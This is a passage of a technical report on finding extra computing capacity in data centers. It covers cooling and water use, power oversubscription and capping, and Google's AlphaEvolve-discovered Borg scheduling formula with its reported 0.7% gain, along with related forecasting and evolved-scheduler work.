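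Google's records show higher PUE in summer. Its fleet-wide PUE was 1.11 in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.08 in the first quarter of 2026. At Storey County, Nevada, PUE was 1.22 and 1.11 in the same two quarters. Henderson, a much hotter Nevada site, reached only 1.12 that summer. Ren and colleagues explain that Henderson evaporates water to help shed heat, while Storey County relies on air alone. At those summer values, 100 MW would support 89 MW of servers in Henderson and 82 MW in Storey County. The real limits would be tighter, because a quarterly average understates PUE on the worst afternoons. Ardestani and colleagues recorded each day's highest one-minute power reading at one of Meta's switchboards and found that cooling power briefly exceeded the planned amount in summer.

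### Water, batteries and slower computing

An operator could also install enough servers for cool weather and deal with the hot hours separately. Suppose the hot spells in the example above last 8 hours a day for four months, or 960 hours a year. A site with 95 MW of servers that cut back to 87 MW during those hours would average about 94 MW, around 8% more than a site with only 87 MW of servers. However, it could not power 8 MW of its expensive hardware during the hot hours.

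Ren and colleagues propose a framework called ComputeAmp to reduce those cutbacks. It combines three measures: evaporating water to cool the site with less electricity, discharging batteries, and slowing or postponing computing. In each period, a controller chooses how much of each to use. It tries to minimize the total over all periods of

λ_w·w + λ_b·|b| + λ_p·C(p* − p)

while keeping p + f(p, w) + b within the site's power limit. Here w is the water used, b is the power flowing into the battery (negative when it discharges), p* is the power the servers want, and p is the power they get. The function f gives the cooling power, which falls as the site uses more water, and C gives the harm done by slowing the servers. The three λ weights set the cost of each measure. During a drought, for example, the operator can raise λ_w until the controller stops using water.

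Evaporative cooling, which uses water, has the largest potential. Ren and colleagues estimate that it can lower the peak hourly PUE by roughly 10–30% compared with dry cooling. They cite Google figures for Central Europe, where it cut the peak from 1.35 to 1.10. By the formula above, that makes room for 23% more IT power. They also estimate that using evaporative cooling at every US data center built after 2023 could support over 10–30 GW of additional computing by 2030. The estimate assumes that otherwise none of those sites would use water, so it includes capacity at sites that would have used water anyway.

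The drawback is heavy demand on local water systems. A site of several hundred megawatts can use millions of gallons a day, often of drinking water, and it uses the most in hot weather, when other users also need more. Storage tanks can spread out the withdrawals but do not remove the risk from drought.

Batteries are standard in data centers, but mainly to keep servers running until backup generators start. Discharging them every hot afternoon leaves less energy for an outage, and in places like Texas the nights may be too short and warm to recharge them fully. New batteries large enough for the job are expensive. Slowing the servers needs no new equipment, but it delays users' work. It is also hard to arrange in colocation data centers, where the building's operator doesn't control the tenants' servers. These sites account for more than half of US data-center energy use.

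The researchers simulated a site in Austin, Texas, from July to September 2023, with servers that drew up to 98.6 MW. Above 35 °C, the site either ran refrigeration, which raised its PUE to 1.18, or evaporated water to keep the PUE near 1.05. At peak load, refrigeration would bring the site's total to 116 MW, above all three limits they tested (100, 105 and 110 MW). Evaporating water would bring it to about 103.5 MW, so a site with a 100 MW limit would still need its batteries. A 25 MWh battery could support the servers for about 15 minutes and a 200 MWh battery for about two hours.

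These results support the basic idea but show little about how much an operator would gain after paying for the tanks and batteries. Ren and colleagues call the simulation a "directional illustration". It left out the option of slowing the servers, and its water-use figure is a lower bound because it ignores leaks and incomplete evaporation. A working controller would also have to forecast weather, water stress and computing demand. The researchers leave the design of such algorithms, including any use of machine learning, to future work.

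### Power oversubscription

Besides saving power on cooling, an operator can find spare power through oversubscription, which uses the gap between the most power the servers could use and what they actually use together. The operator has to forecast the highest combined use and limit power to servers doing less urgent work if the forecast proves too low. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) stresses that the method depends on equipment that monitors total power use and slows servers before the total reaches the limit.

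The most detailed public study of this for language models is Microsoft's *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), which measured power use in production clusters and found headroom of about 21% in inference clusters and about 3% in training clusters. An inference server draws the most power while it processes a user's prompt and less while it generates the answer. Different servers process prompts at different times, so the cluster's peak power is lower than the sum of the individual servers' peaks.

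Suppose 100 servers with a peak of 10 kW each share a 1 MW supply. With 21% headroom, their combined draw never exceeds 790 kW, so the operator could install 126 servers and stay within the supply. With 130 servers, the total could reach 1,027 kW, so the operator would need a way to limit the power some of them draw. The researchers' system, POLCA, aims for about this level. In simulations based on production power patterns, it allowed 30% more servers with little loss of performance.

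The main difficulty was reducing GPU power quickly enough. An overload on the backup power equipment has to end within 10 seconds, but the controls a cloud operator could use from outside a customer's virtual machine took up to 40 seconds to cap a GPU, and sometimes failed without reporting an error. An emergency brake worked within 5 seconds, but it brought the GPUs almost to a halt. Only customers could use the faster controls inside their virtual machines. A cloud operator therefore had to leave a wider safety margin than it would have chosen based on the power measurements alone.

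Newer chips have eased this problem. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that operators with access to the internal controls can cap the power of Nvidia's B200 generation in far less than 40 seconds. Its controller sets separate power caps for GPUs that read prompts and GPUs that write answers. It cut a server's average power by 22.6%, which the paper converts into about 29% more serving capacity on the same power budget. That conversion is optimistic because it uses average power, while circuit breakers respond to peaks. The test also covered only one server, and the energy saving was about half as large when measured against the chip vendor's own power-saving profile instead of against no control.

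Machine learning helps most with deciding what to slow down. A cloud company usually cannot see what its customers' virtual machines are doing, so it does not know which ones can tolerate a delay. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020), based on Microsoft's Azure, describes models that predict which virtual machines are critical. The scheduler uses these predictions to spread virtual machines across servers to reduce overloads. When an overload does occur, the capping system protects the critical machines and slows the others. Better predictions let the operator oversubscribe further at the same risk to customers.

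### Power limits in training clusters

Large training jobs leave less room for this approach, because thousands of accelerators work in step and reach their peak power use together. If a power cap slows one chip, the others must wait for it, so slowing a few chips a lot delays the job more than slowing all of them a little. Ardestani and colleagues write that older capping systems, including Google's Thunderbolt and Facebook's Dynamo, often cut power limits sharply or evict running tasks, which can interrupt a training job.

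Meta's alternative, Dimmer, measures the load on each power device every second and averages it over seven seconds. When the average nears 97% of the device's limit, Dimmer gradually lowers the power limits of the chips that device feeds, starting with smaller jobs. This is fast enough because a main switchboard can carry 1.2 times its rated load for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips. A server that loses contact with Dimmer returns to a power limit that is safe for the whole site.

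In one test, engineers lowered a device's power limit by 22% and ran a demanding, high-priority job for a minute. Dimmer cut the average power of the low-priority servers by about 7%, but their chips stayed capped for six minutes after the job ended. Frequent short peaks could therefore slow low-priority work for much longer than the peaks last.

Meta's figures also show that little of the total gain came from control during operation. The planners had to set a power limit 6–12 months before the chips were generally available, using limited data from the vendor. Choosing 960 W instead of the maximum 1,200 W let the power budget cover 86,000 chips rather than 74,000 and raised total throughput by about 10%. After installation, engineers found that the racks' power meters read too high, and corrected measurements let them raise the limit to 1,020 W for another 2%. Dimmer, which controls power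 during operation, added about 2% more. It follows a fixed rule and required no machine learning.

Synchronized training also causes power swings. When the chips pause to exchange data, their power drops together and then jumps back, and across a whole site these swings can damage equipment or disturb the grid. Power caps lower the peaks, as *Lit Silicon* points out, and batteries can absorb some of the variation. Meta fills the dips with dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 W per chip and are scaled back when they interfere with real work. These calculations removed the training-related swings and reduced performance by less than 3%. But they also use power without producing anything, so a site that uses more of its power budget is not necessarily doing more useful computing.

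### Cutting load for an earlier grid connection

Some sites can get power sooner by agreeing to use less when the grid is short of power. Ren and colleagues call this a non-firm arrangement. They cite *Flexible data centers*, a 2025 report from Camus, Encoord and Princeton's ZERO Lab, on using it to speed up grid connections. Each cut typically lasts a few hours. An operator can meet it by moving work elsewhere, discharging batteries or, where the rules allow, running backup generators. Google says it already uses flexible demand, when possible, to help grids through their hours of highest need.

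The potential gain is large compared with the gain from a better PUE. Suppose a site agrees to cut its power by 25% for 100 hours a year. If computing fell in proportion, the site would lose about 0.3% of its annual output, or roughly one day's work. Connecting even a month earlier would make up for many years of such cuts.

The loss could be smaller, because cutting an accelerator's power reduces its performance by a smaller percentage. Ardestani and colleagues expected a GB200 to lose 12% of its performance when its power limit fell by 25%, from 1,200 W to 900 W. But a site that runs its chips at 1,020 W has already made some of the cuts that reduce performance least, and a further 25% cut would take the chips below 800 W, where memory is also slower.

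The agreement is harder to keep because the grid is often under most stress on hot summer afternoons, when cooling also needs the most power. If a 100 MW site had to cut its draw to 75 MW while its PUE was 1.15, only 65 MW would reach the servers, compared with 87 MW in the same weather without the cut.

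## AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's clusters

A server can have all the power it needs and still have capacity that no job can use. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper describes how Google DeepMind used language models to search for a scheduling rule that would reduce this stranded capacity in Google's data centers. The search produced a four-term formula, which Google then adopted across its fleet.

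### How a poor placement strands capacity

Jobs arrive one at a time, each with its own CPU and memory requirements. The scheduler has to choose a machine for each job without information about later jobs' requirements. Google DeepMind's researchers treat this as an online vector bin-packing problem, in which the machines are bins and the jobs are items. Each item has two sizes, CPU and memory, and both must fit in the bin.

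Suppose machine X has 4 CPUs and 32 GB of memory free, and machine Y has 8 CPUs and 16 GB free. A job that needs 4 CPUs and 8 GB would fit on either. If the scheduler puts it on X, X has no CPUs left, so its remaining 24 GB of memory is stranded. A second job that needs 4 CPUs and 32 GB then fits on neither machine, even though together they have 8 CPUs and 40 GB free. If the scheduler puts the first job on Y instead, the second fits on X.

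Borg makes this kind of choice constantly. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that the median Borg cluster had about 10,000 machines and that several clusters received more than 10,000 tasks a minute. (A task is one running copy of a job's program. The AlphaEvolve researchers refer only to jobs.) To place a task, Borg first looks for machines that have enough available capacity and meet the task's requirements, such as a particular type of processor. It then scores those machines and picks the best.

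Google's engineers had already revised the scoring by hand. Borg's original rule spread work across all machines, which left room for spikes in demand but broke free capacity into pieces too small for large tasks. Filling each machine as tightly as possible keeps some machines empty, but it hurts programs whose demand comes in bursts or whose owners requested too few resources. By 2015 Borg used a compromise intended to reduce stranded resources, and Verma and colleagues report that it packed jobs 3–5% more efficiently than tight filling did. AlphaEvolve's search started from whatever rule Borg was using at the time, so its gain was in addition to what years of manual work had achieved.

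### How AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule

AlphaEvolve needs a program to start from and a way to score alternatives automatically. Once engineers have supplied both, the software repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an earlier version of the program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt for a language model, together with their scores and any background information from the engineers.
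3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. An automatic test scores the changed program. For scheduling, the test was the simulator with past snapshots of Google's fleet.
5. The software stores the program and its score in the database. The best programs become starting points for later rounds, and the database also keeps a variety of others so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

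Google's researchers found the scheduling rule with an early version of this system, so some details may have been different. For example, the *AlphaEvolve* white paper lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro as the language models, but an older model presumably wrote the rule. Google said in its May 2025 announcement of *AlphaEvolve* that the rule had already been in production for over a year, and it did not release Gemini 2.0 until December 2024.

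Google has not published how many candidate rules the search tried. In a different use of AlphaEvolve, the payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks to speed up the training of a machine-learning model, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

Google has had detailed simulators of Borg for many years. Verma and colleagues describe one called Fauxmaster, which runs a complete copy of the software that manages a real cluster, but with simulated machines. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which restores the saved state of a real cluster, runs the scheduling algorithm and calculates how much work the cluster does per unit of computing it uses. One run takes 1 to 18 hours, and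 extra computers don't make it faster. It isn't clear whether AlphaEvolve used either simulator. Even the slower one would have been practical, because AlphaEvolve can test many candidates in parallel and its developers consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible.

A scheduling simulator can run the real scheduling code, whereas the simulated cooling plants that researchers use to test learned controllers have to approximate the physics of water and air. The jobs are harder to represent because they arrive and finish at unpredictable times and may use far fewer resources than they requested.

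After the search, the researchers tested the new rule on recent snapshots that they had not used to develop it. This test can show whether the rule does well only on the jobs used to select it but, as with simulated cooling, it cannot reveal errors in the simulator. Finding those requires a trial on real clusters.

It is also unclear how much the evolutionary part of the search contributed. Results got worse when the researchers made every round start again from the original program, but they tested this on two mathematical problems, not on scheduling. They also don't compare the new rule with what an engineer could have found by trying a few dozen formulas in the same simulator. The formula is simple enough that someone could have written it by hand, although nobody at Google seems to have done so.

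### What the formula does

For each machine, let *c* be the job's CPU request divided by the machine's free CPU, and let *m* be its memory request divided by the machine's free memory. If a job needs 2 CPUs and the machine has 4 free, *c* is 0.5. The function that Google published is:

**score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)**

The machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, is the best match. The table shows the scores of five illustrative machines for a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB.

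| Free on the machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 | −3.25 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.0 | −2.25 |
| 16 CPUs, 128 GB | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.19 | 2.5 | −2.69 |
| 4 CPUs, 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.56 | 8.125 | −8.69 |

The two ratios, m/c and c/m, measure balance. They add up to 2 when the job would take the same share of the machine's free CPU as of its free memory, and to more than 2 otherwise. The shares are equal when the job needs memory and CPU in the same proportion as the machine has them free. The job in the table needs 4 GB per CPU. The machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free also has 4 GB per CPU, and would keep that proportion after taking the job. The machine with 4 CPUs and 32 GB free has 8 GB per CPU, and the job would leave it with 2 CPUs and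 24 GB, or 12 GB per CPU. More jobs like this one would use up its CPUs and strand the rest of its memory.

The penalty for imbalance starts small but grows quickly. A machine loses 0.5 points compared with a perfect match when one share is twice the other, and more than 6 when one share is eight times the other, as on the last machine in the table.

The sum, c + m, gives machines with more free capacity a higher score. The machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free and the one with 16 CPUs and 64 GB free both match the job's proportions exactly, but the larger one scores 0.75 points higher because the job would take up a smaller share of its free capacity. Extra room can also outweigh a mild imbalance, so the machine with 16 CPUs and 128 GB free scores higher than the one with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, even though the smaller machine matches the job's proportions better.

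There is a limit to this because the job has to fit, so neither share can be more than 1 and their sum can't be more than 2. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the ratios alone add up to over 4, and the machine scores lower than any machine with a perfect match, even one that the job would fill completely. In the earlier example, the formula gives machine X −5.5 and machine Y −3.0 for the first job. Choosing the higher score puts that job on Y and leaves room for the second job on X.

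The higher score for roomy machines is surprising because it tends to spread jobs out, which Verma and colleagues found fragments free capacity. Google hasn't explained why it helps, but a mismatched job may do less harm on a roomy machine. The machines with 4 CPUs and 32 GB free and with 16 CPUs and 128 GB free both have 8 GB per CPU. The example job would raise that to 12 GB per CPU on the smaller machine but only to about 8.6 on the larger one. Other parts of Borg's scoring can also counteract spreading, such as an addition Google Research developed that uses predicted finishing times to leave more machines empty.

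The formula contains no numbers fitted to Google's data, and all four terms have the same weight. If the function is tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, as Google says, the tailoring must lie in the choice of terms. Other operators could easily try it, but they may not get the same gain if their jobs ask for CPU and memory in different proportions or if their existing rule already suits their jobs better.

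### From score to placement

The formula is only one factor in where Borg places a job, so a machine with a slightly worse packing score could still be the better choice overall. Borg assigns each job to the machine with the best score "among other objectives", according to the *AlphaEvolve* white paper, which doesn't specify the formula's weight. Verma and colleagues listed several such objectives in 2015. Borg tried to interrupt as few running tasks as possible and to spread the copies of a program across different power supplies, so that one failure would not stop them all. It also favored machines that already had the program's software, because installing it took about 80% of the typical 25-second startup time.

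At that time, Borg also scored only some of the machines. It checked machines in random order until it had found enough suitable ones, then chose the best of those. If it still works this way, it may never consider the machine that would score highest in the whole cluster.

The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and capable of running the job, so a bad formula could not put a job on an unsuitable machine. The researchers call the resulting placements "effectively correct by construction". This makes the formula much safer to deploy than a learned cooling controller, which needs its own safeguards against overheating the servers. A bad formula could still strand more capacity or make jobs wait longer, but engineers could switch back to the old one.

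The researchers chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the placement decisions. They say AlphaEvolve's code performed better, though they give no figures, and was also easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. If a job ends up on an unexpected machine, an engineer can recalculate the scores by hand, as in the table above. It is much harder to find out why a neural network with thousands or millions of weights ranked one machine above another.

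This matters at Google because each person looks after a few tens of thousands of machines, according to Verma and colleagues. Speed also matters, because Borg normally worked through its queue of waiting tasks in less than half a second, and its engineers already saved old scores for reuse because they thought scoring took too much computation to repeat each time. The AlphaEvolve formula takes four divisions and a few additions, while a neural network would probably take far more arithmetic for each machine.

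### What the 0.7% measures

After the new rule outperformed the old one in simulation, Google deployed it across its fleet. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. In a cluster of 10,000 machines, that equals the capacity of 70 machines.

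The rule raised the fleet's usable capacity once, by 0.7% of the total. "Continuously" means that this gain lasts from year to year. A further gain would need a better rule.

Google's data centers use 4.8 GW on average, and 0.7% of that is 34 MW, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the gain. The rule lets machines that are already running take on more jobs, so it does not save 34 MW of electricity and may raise power use slightly. The 34 MW figure overstates the gain if Google's 0.7% counts only CPU and memory, because accelerators use part of the electricity.

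Google doesn't say how it combined CPU and memory into a single percentage. For example, if the rule recovered 1% of the fleet's CPUs and 0.4% of its memory, the simple average would be 0.7%, but the value of the gain would depend on which was scarcer.

Nor does Google give the share of capacity that was in use or stranded beforehand. If jobs occupied 70% of the fleet's capacity, filling another 0.7% of the total would mean 1% more work. If they occupied 90%, it would mean about 0.8% more. The amount stranded matters for what is left to gain. If 3.5% of capacity was stranded under the old rule, the new one recovered a fifth of it. If 14% was stranded, the new rule recovered only a twentieth, and a better rule might recover much more. (These percentages are illustrative.)

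Google gives no error range for the 0.7% and doesn't describe how it made the comparison. Once every cluster used the new rule, none remained on the old one for comparison. Google could have compared clusters during the rollout, compared the months before and after, or simulated the old rule on new data. A before-and-after comparison would be the weakest of these, since the mix of jobs and machines changes constantly and could easily shift the result by more than 0.7%. Akhauri and colleagues note that Borg's efficiency varies with the time of day, the hardware and the programs running in a cluster, and that the packing algorithm itself has some randomness. A fleet as large as Google's can average out much of this noise, so a precise measurement is possible, but Google hasn't published enough detail to tell whether it made one.

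Google doesn't give the simulator's prediction, so it is also hard to judge how well the measurements confirmed the simulation. The measured 0.7% would be close to a prediction of 0.8%, but only about a third of a prediction of 2%.

Crowding offsets some of the recovered capacity. Programs on the same machine compete for shared parts such as the processor's caches, so filling a machine slows everything on it a little. Verma and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a machine's CPU use slowed its programs by less than 2%. At that rate, a 0.7% increase would slow them by less than 0.14%, which would cancel at most a fifth of the gain. This is a rough estimate, because the measurements are over ten years old and CPU use and the number of tasks together explained only 5% of the variation in speed, but it suggests that crowding doesn't cancel out the benefit.

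Google also doesn't have to fill the recovered capacity with jobs. It could add the 0.7% to the reserve that Verma and colleagues describe, or buy fewer machines.

The biggest omission for AI is a breakdown of the 0.7% between ordinary servers and accelerators. The formula contains only CPU and memory, although the announcement of *AlphaEvolve* refers to Google's "worldwide compute resources", which sounds as if it includes everything. The formula could improve the use of CPUs and memory in machines that also hold accelerators, but it has no term for whether the accelerators themselves are free. The 0.7% therefore does not mean 0.7% more GPUs and TPUs, and any benefit to AI training is likely to be mostly indirect.

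No independent check of the 0.7% figure seems to have been published. VentureBeat interviewed two of AlphaEvolve's developers in 2025 and repeated the figure without testing it. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a research survey, compares AlphaEvolve's scheduling work with several similar systems that also use simulators for testing. AlphaEvolve is the only one with reported use in production, but the survey relies on Google's own account of the result.

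Outsiders could test part of the claim by running the formula in a simulator on job records that Google has published from some of its clusters, including a month of data from May 2011, and comparing it with other packing rules. They could not reproduce the 0.7%, because Google has not published the rule that the formula replaced or the rest of Borg's current scoring.

Even so, there are good reasons to believe the rule helps. Its logic makes sense, the claimed gain is modest, and Google had kept it in production for over a year before announcing it. A company with that much money invested in servers has little reason to keep a rule that wastes them. The size of the gain is less certain, because outsiders can't tell whether it is, say, half a percent or one percent.

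### Later uses at Google

In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and reported several new results, including more efficient cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast store for data that programs are likely to need again, and a replacement policy decides what to remove when the cache is full. According to Google, AlphaEvolve found the new policies in two days, whereas earlier work of this kind had taken people months. This saved engineers' time, but Google gives no figure for how much faster the caches made its programs.

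AlphaEvolve also improved the rules that Spanner, Google's distributed database, uses to merge files. Spanner stores new data in sorted files and later merges them to keep the data easy to search. Each merge writes existing data to storage again, so Spanner writes much more data than its users send it, which engineers call write amplification. The improved rules reduced write amplification by 20%. If Spanner had been writing 10 GB for every 1 GB of new data, for example, it would now write 8 GB. This reduces the load on storage equipment and probably saves some processor time, but it doesn't mean that Spanner needs 20% less computing.

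AlphaEvolve also "provided insights" for new methods in compilers, which translate code into processor instructions. These methods reduced the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%. Two months later, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius repeated the figure but made the slightly stronger claim that AlphaEvolve itself produced the reduction.

The same method has worked on several other parts of Google's systems, which suggests that its success with the scheduling rule wasn't luck. These other results can't be added to the 0.7% because they are measured in engineering time, data written and storage space, and Google hasn't converted any of them into a share of its computing capacity.

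Google doesn't appear to have updated the 0.7% figure. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, December 2025) repeated it without a new measurement. Neither the May 2026 update nor the July article by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius gives a scheduling figure. Kohli and Vahdat, two Google executives, say only that AlphaEvolve is making the company's infrastructure more efficient. The gain may have changed since the first measurement, because Google has added new machines and the mix of jobs has shifted. Google may also have replaced the formula with a better one.

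## Forecasting demand and evolving schedulers elsewhere

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule packs jobs by the CPU and memory they request. People usually request more than their jobs need, because a job crashes if it runs out of memory. A machine can therefore be fully reserved while much of its capacity sits idle. An operator can use that idle capacity by forecasting what each job will actually use and packing jobs by the forecast.

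### Overcommitment and its risks

Overcommitment means promising jobs more capacity than a machine has, because they rarely use all they request at once. For example, if a machine has 100 cores and each job requests 10 but peaks at 6, a scheduler that goes by requests stops at ten jobs, which use at most 60 cores. A scheduler that goes by forecast peaks could place fourteen jobs, which request 140 cores but use at most 84. The machine would then do 40% more work and still have 16 cores to spare.

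The 16 spare cores protect against a forecast that is too low. Fourteen jobs fit as long as they average no more than 7.1 cores each, so their real peaks can be 19% above the forecast before the machine runs out of cores. Sixteen jobs would also fit by the forecast, but peaks just over 4% above it would exceed the machine's capacity.

The harm from running out depends on the resource. If all fourteen jobs needed their full 10 cores at once, each would get about 71% of the CPU time it needed and would slow down. Running out of memory is worse, because the scheduler has to evict a job, which restarts elsewhere and loses any unsaved progress. An operator who sets the margin too thin can therefore end up with fuller machines that do less useful work.

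How much spare capacity is needed depends on whether jobs tend to exceed their forecasts at the same time. Suppose the peaks of fourteen jobs average 6 cores each, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 1.5 × √14, or 5.6 cores, and the chance of needing more than 100 cores is about 0.2%. If one surge of users raises demand from all fourteen jobs together, the standard deviation is 1.5 × 14, or 21 cores, and the chance is about 22%.

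In their 2015 paper on Borg, Verma and colleagues explain that the scheduler first reserves everything a task requests. After five minutes it starts lowering the reservation towards the task's actual use plus a margin, and it raises the reservation quickly if use climbs. About 20% of the workload in a typical cluster runs in the capacity this frees. That work is low-priority, and important tasks never depend on the freed capacity. To choose the margin, the engineers tried tighter settings on a live cluster and saw slightly more out-of-memory failures. They decided the extra capacity was worth it and adopted a middle setting elsewhere.

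### Predicting what jobs will use

Google later automated the requests themselves. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sets each job's CPU and memory limits from the history of its earlier runs, using machine learning and hand-tuned rules. If it cut the limit in the example from 10 cores to 7, fourteen jobs would fit without any overcommitment. Slack, the part of a job's limit that it doesn't use, averaged 23% for jobs under Autopilot and 46% for jobs with manual limits. At those rates, work that uses 54 cores would need a reservation of about 70 cores under Autopilot and 100 with manual limits. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by out-of-memory errors by a factor of ten.

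The drop in slack overstates the gain in capacity, because Borg was already running low-priority work on some of the unused reservations. The two averages also cover different jobs, and the ones people kept under manual control may have been harder to predict.

A cloud company knows less about its customers' programs than Google knows about its own, so Microsoft set out to predict the behavior of each virtual machine (VM), the software-defined computer that a customer rents. *Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, 2017) describes models that learn from past VMs and place each new one in a broad category, such as a range of peak CPU use or of lifetime. The predictions were right 79–90% of the time, depending on the quantity predicted. The researchers modified the scheduler of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to use these predictions when overcommitting servers. In simulations with real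 VM records, this raised utilization while keeping servers from running out of capacity. Microsoft later extended the approach to power oversubscription.

More recent work at Google predicts how long a VM will last. Grouping VMs that will end at about the same time on one server leaves more servers empty, but a single VM that outlives its forecast can keep a whole server occupied. To deal with this, *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2025) predicts a range of possible lifetimes and revises the forecast as the VM runs. Suppose nine in ten VMs of some type end after an hour and the rest run for 100 hours. The average lifetime is 10.9 hours, but no VM lasts close to that long. Any VM still running after two hours will run for another 98, so the scheduler can treat its server as occupied for that time.

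Google uses this approach in production. The researchers report that it raised the share of empty servers by 2.3–9.2 percentage points and reduced stranded CPU by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2%. If the CPU and memory figures are percentages of what was stranded, the gains are small. For example, if 10% of CPU were stranded, a 3% reduction would free only 0.3% of total CPU.

### Predicting a scheduler's results from text

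Google has also used machine learning to predict how well the scheduler as a whole will perform. Engineers can test new settings in Borg's digital twin, but each simulation takes up to 18 hours. Akhauri and colleagues trained a language model on the twin's past results to estimate the outcome almost immediately.

The model predicts how many millions of instructions per second a cluster executes for each unit of computing it uses. Its input is a text file describing the cluster's location, its machines, the scheduler's settings, the time of the measurements and how fast particular jobs ran on particular machines. A conventional statistical model would need this information as a table with fixed columns, but the list of jobs varies in length and new types of machine keep appearing. Engineers can add the new information to a text file.

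The output is also text. The model writes the predicted number digit by digit, and researchers can sample many answers to see how much they vary. A wide spread shows that the outcome is uncertain, perhaps because the cluster's load is unpredictable. The model has only 60 million parameters, and the researchers trained it from scratch with no ordinary language in the training data.

The correlation between its predicted ranking of outcomes and the actual ranking averaged 0.9 across the fleet and reached 0.99 on the best clusters (1 would be a perfect ranking). Its mean squared error was about a hundredth that of models using tables. Adapting it to a cluster outside its training data took 500 examples and a few minutes of training on one GPU.

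These scores may overstate how well the model forecasts, because the researchers shuffled each cluster's records from a given month before dividing them into training and test sets. The model was often filling gaps in a month it had partly trained on, which is easier than predicting the next month. Any systematic error in the digital twin would also pass into a model trained on its results.

The model can replace the twin only for some purposes. Its input includes the settings of the existing packing algorithm but not the algorithm's code, so it can help engineers tune Borg but could not have scored the new formulas that AlphaEvolve wrote. Later work moves toward scoring code. According to *LASER* (2025), Akhauri and other researchers extended the method to predict performance from program code in 17 languages. *LASER* itself uses a language model to forecast demand, estimating the running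 time and resources of jobs that check chip designs.

### Evolved schedulers outside Google

Other groups have tried to get results like AlphaEvolve's on public data. Two studies use VM requests recorded by Huawei Cloud and compare their schedulers with best-fit, a textbook rule that places each VM on the fullest server with room for it.

In *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025), Li, Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite a scheduler over 300 rounds, which took seven to eight hours. They scored each version by the number of virtual machines it placed on a small simulated cluster. The best version placed 1,526 on average, 10% more than the 1,387 placed by the best-fit heuristic. The researchers call the experiments preliminary.

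Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents*, used about 125,000 requests spanning over a year and a simulated cluster of 50 servers. Their search started from best-fit, took about 12 hours and cost $63 in fees for the language model, GPT-4. Each test run ended at the first VM that did not fit anywhere. The researchers scored each scheduler by the number of VMs it had placed by then, as a percentage of the most that could have been placed with all the requests known in advance. Best-fit scored 92.6%. The new scheduler, MiCo, scored 96.9%, or about 4.6% more VMs than best-fit. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning scored 85.8%. MiCo's advantage over the neural network supports the AlphaEvolve researchers' preference for evolved code, although the two teams compared different systems.

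Both gains are larger than Google's 0.7%, but the numbers measure different things. Google's is a share of fleet capacity, while these count the VMs placed on small clusters before the first request that doesn't fit, and a real cloud wouldn't stop there. The baselines also differ, since best-fit has been in the literature since the 1970s and AlphaEvolve had to beat a rule that Google's engineers had spent years refining. MiCo switches between several rules, but Wu and colleagues also evolved a single rule for the whole period, which is closer to what AlphaEvolve did. That rule reached 94.0%, or about 1.5% more VMs than best-fit. The two studies share two authors, so they aren't fully independent.

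Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley (*Barbarians at the Gate*, 2025) tested the method on a wider set of problems with OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve's main ideas. In most of their case studies, it found designs that matched or beat the best human ones within a few hours, for at most a few tens of dollars.

One of these problems was scheduling spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that a provider rents out cheaply but can take back at short notice. A customer with a deadline has to decide when to risk using them, when to pay full price and, if several regions are available, when to move the job. The evolved policy saved roughly 30% more than one developed by experts. The 30% refers to the savings, not the bill. If the experts' policy cut a $100 bill to $60, saving 30% more would cut it to $48, which is 20% lower.

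A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reports a smaller improvement on the multi-region problem, 17% over a strong baseline. It also reports results for ordering database transactions. When transactions had to be ordered as they arrived, the search only rediscovered the best known method. It beat a strong baseline by 34% when all transactions were known beforehand, but the researchers knew of no published solution to compare it with. Gains were therefore easiest to find where people had done less work, which is also a reason not to expect Google's scheduler to improve by 10% or 30%.

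Cheaper spot computing mainly benefits the customer. It adds useful computing to the provider's fleet only if the customer's job runs on machines that would otherwise be idle.

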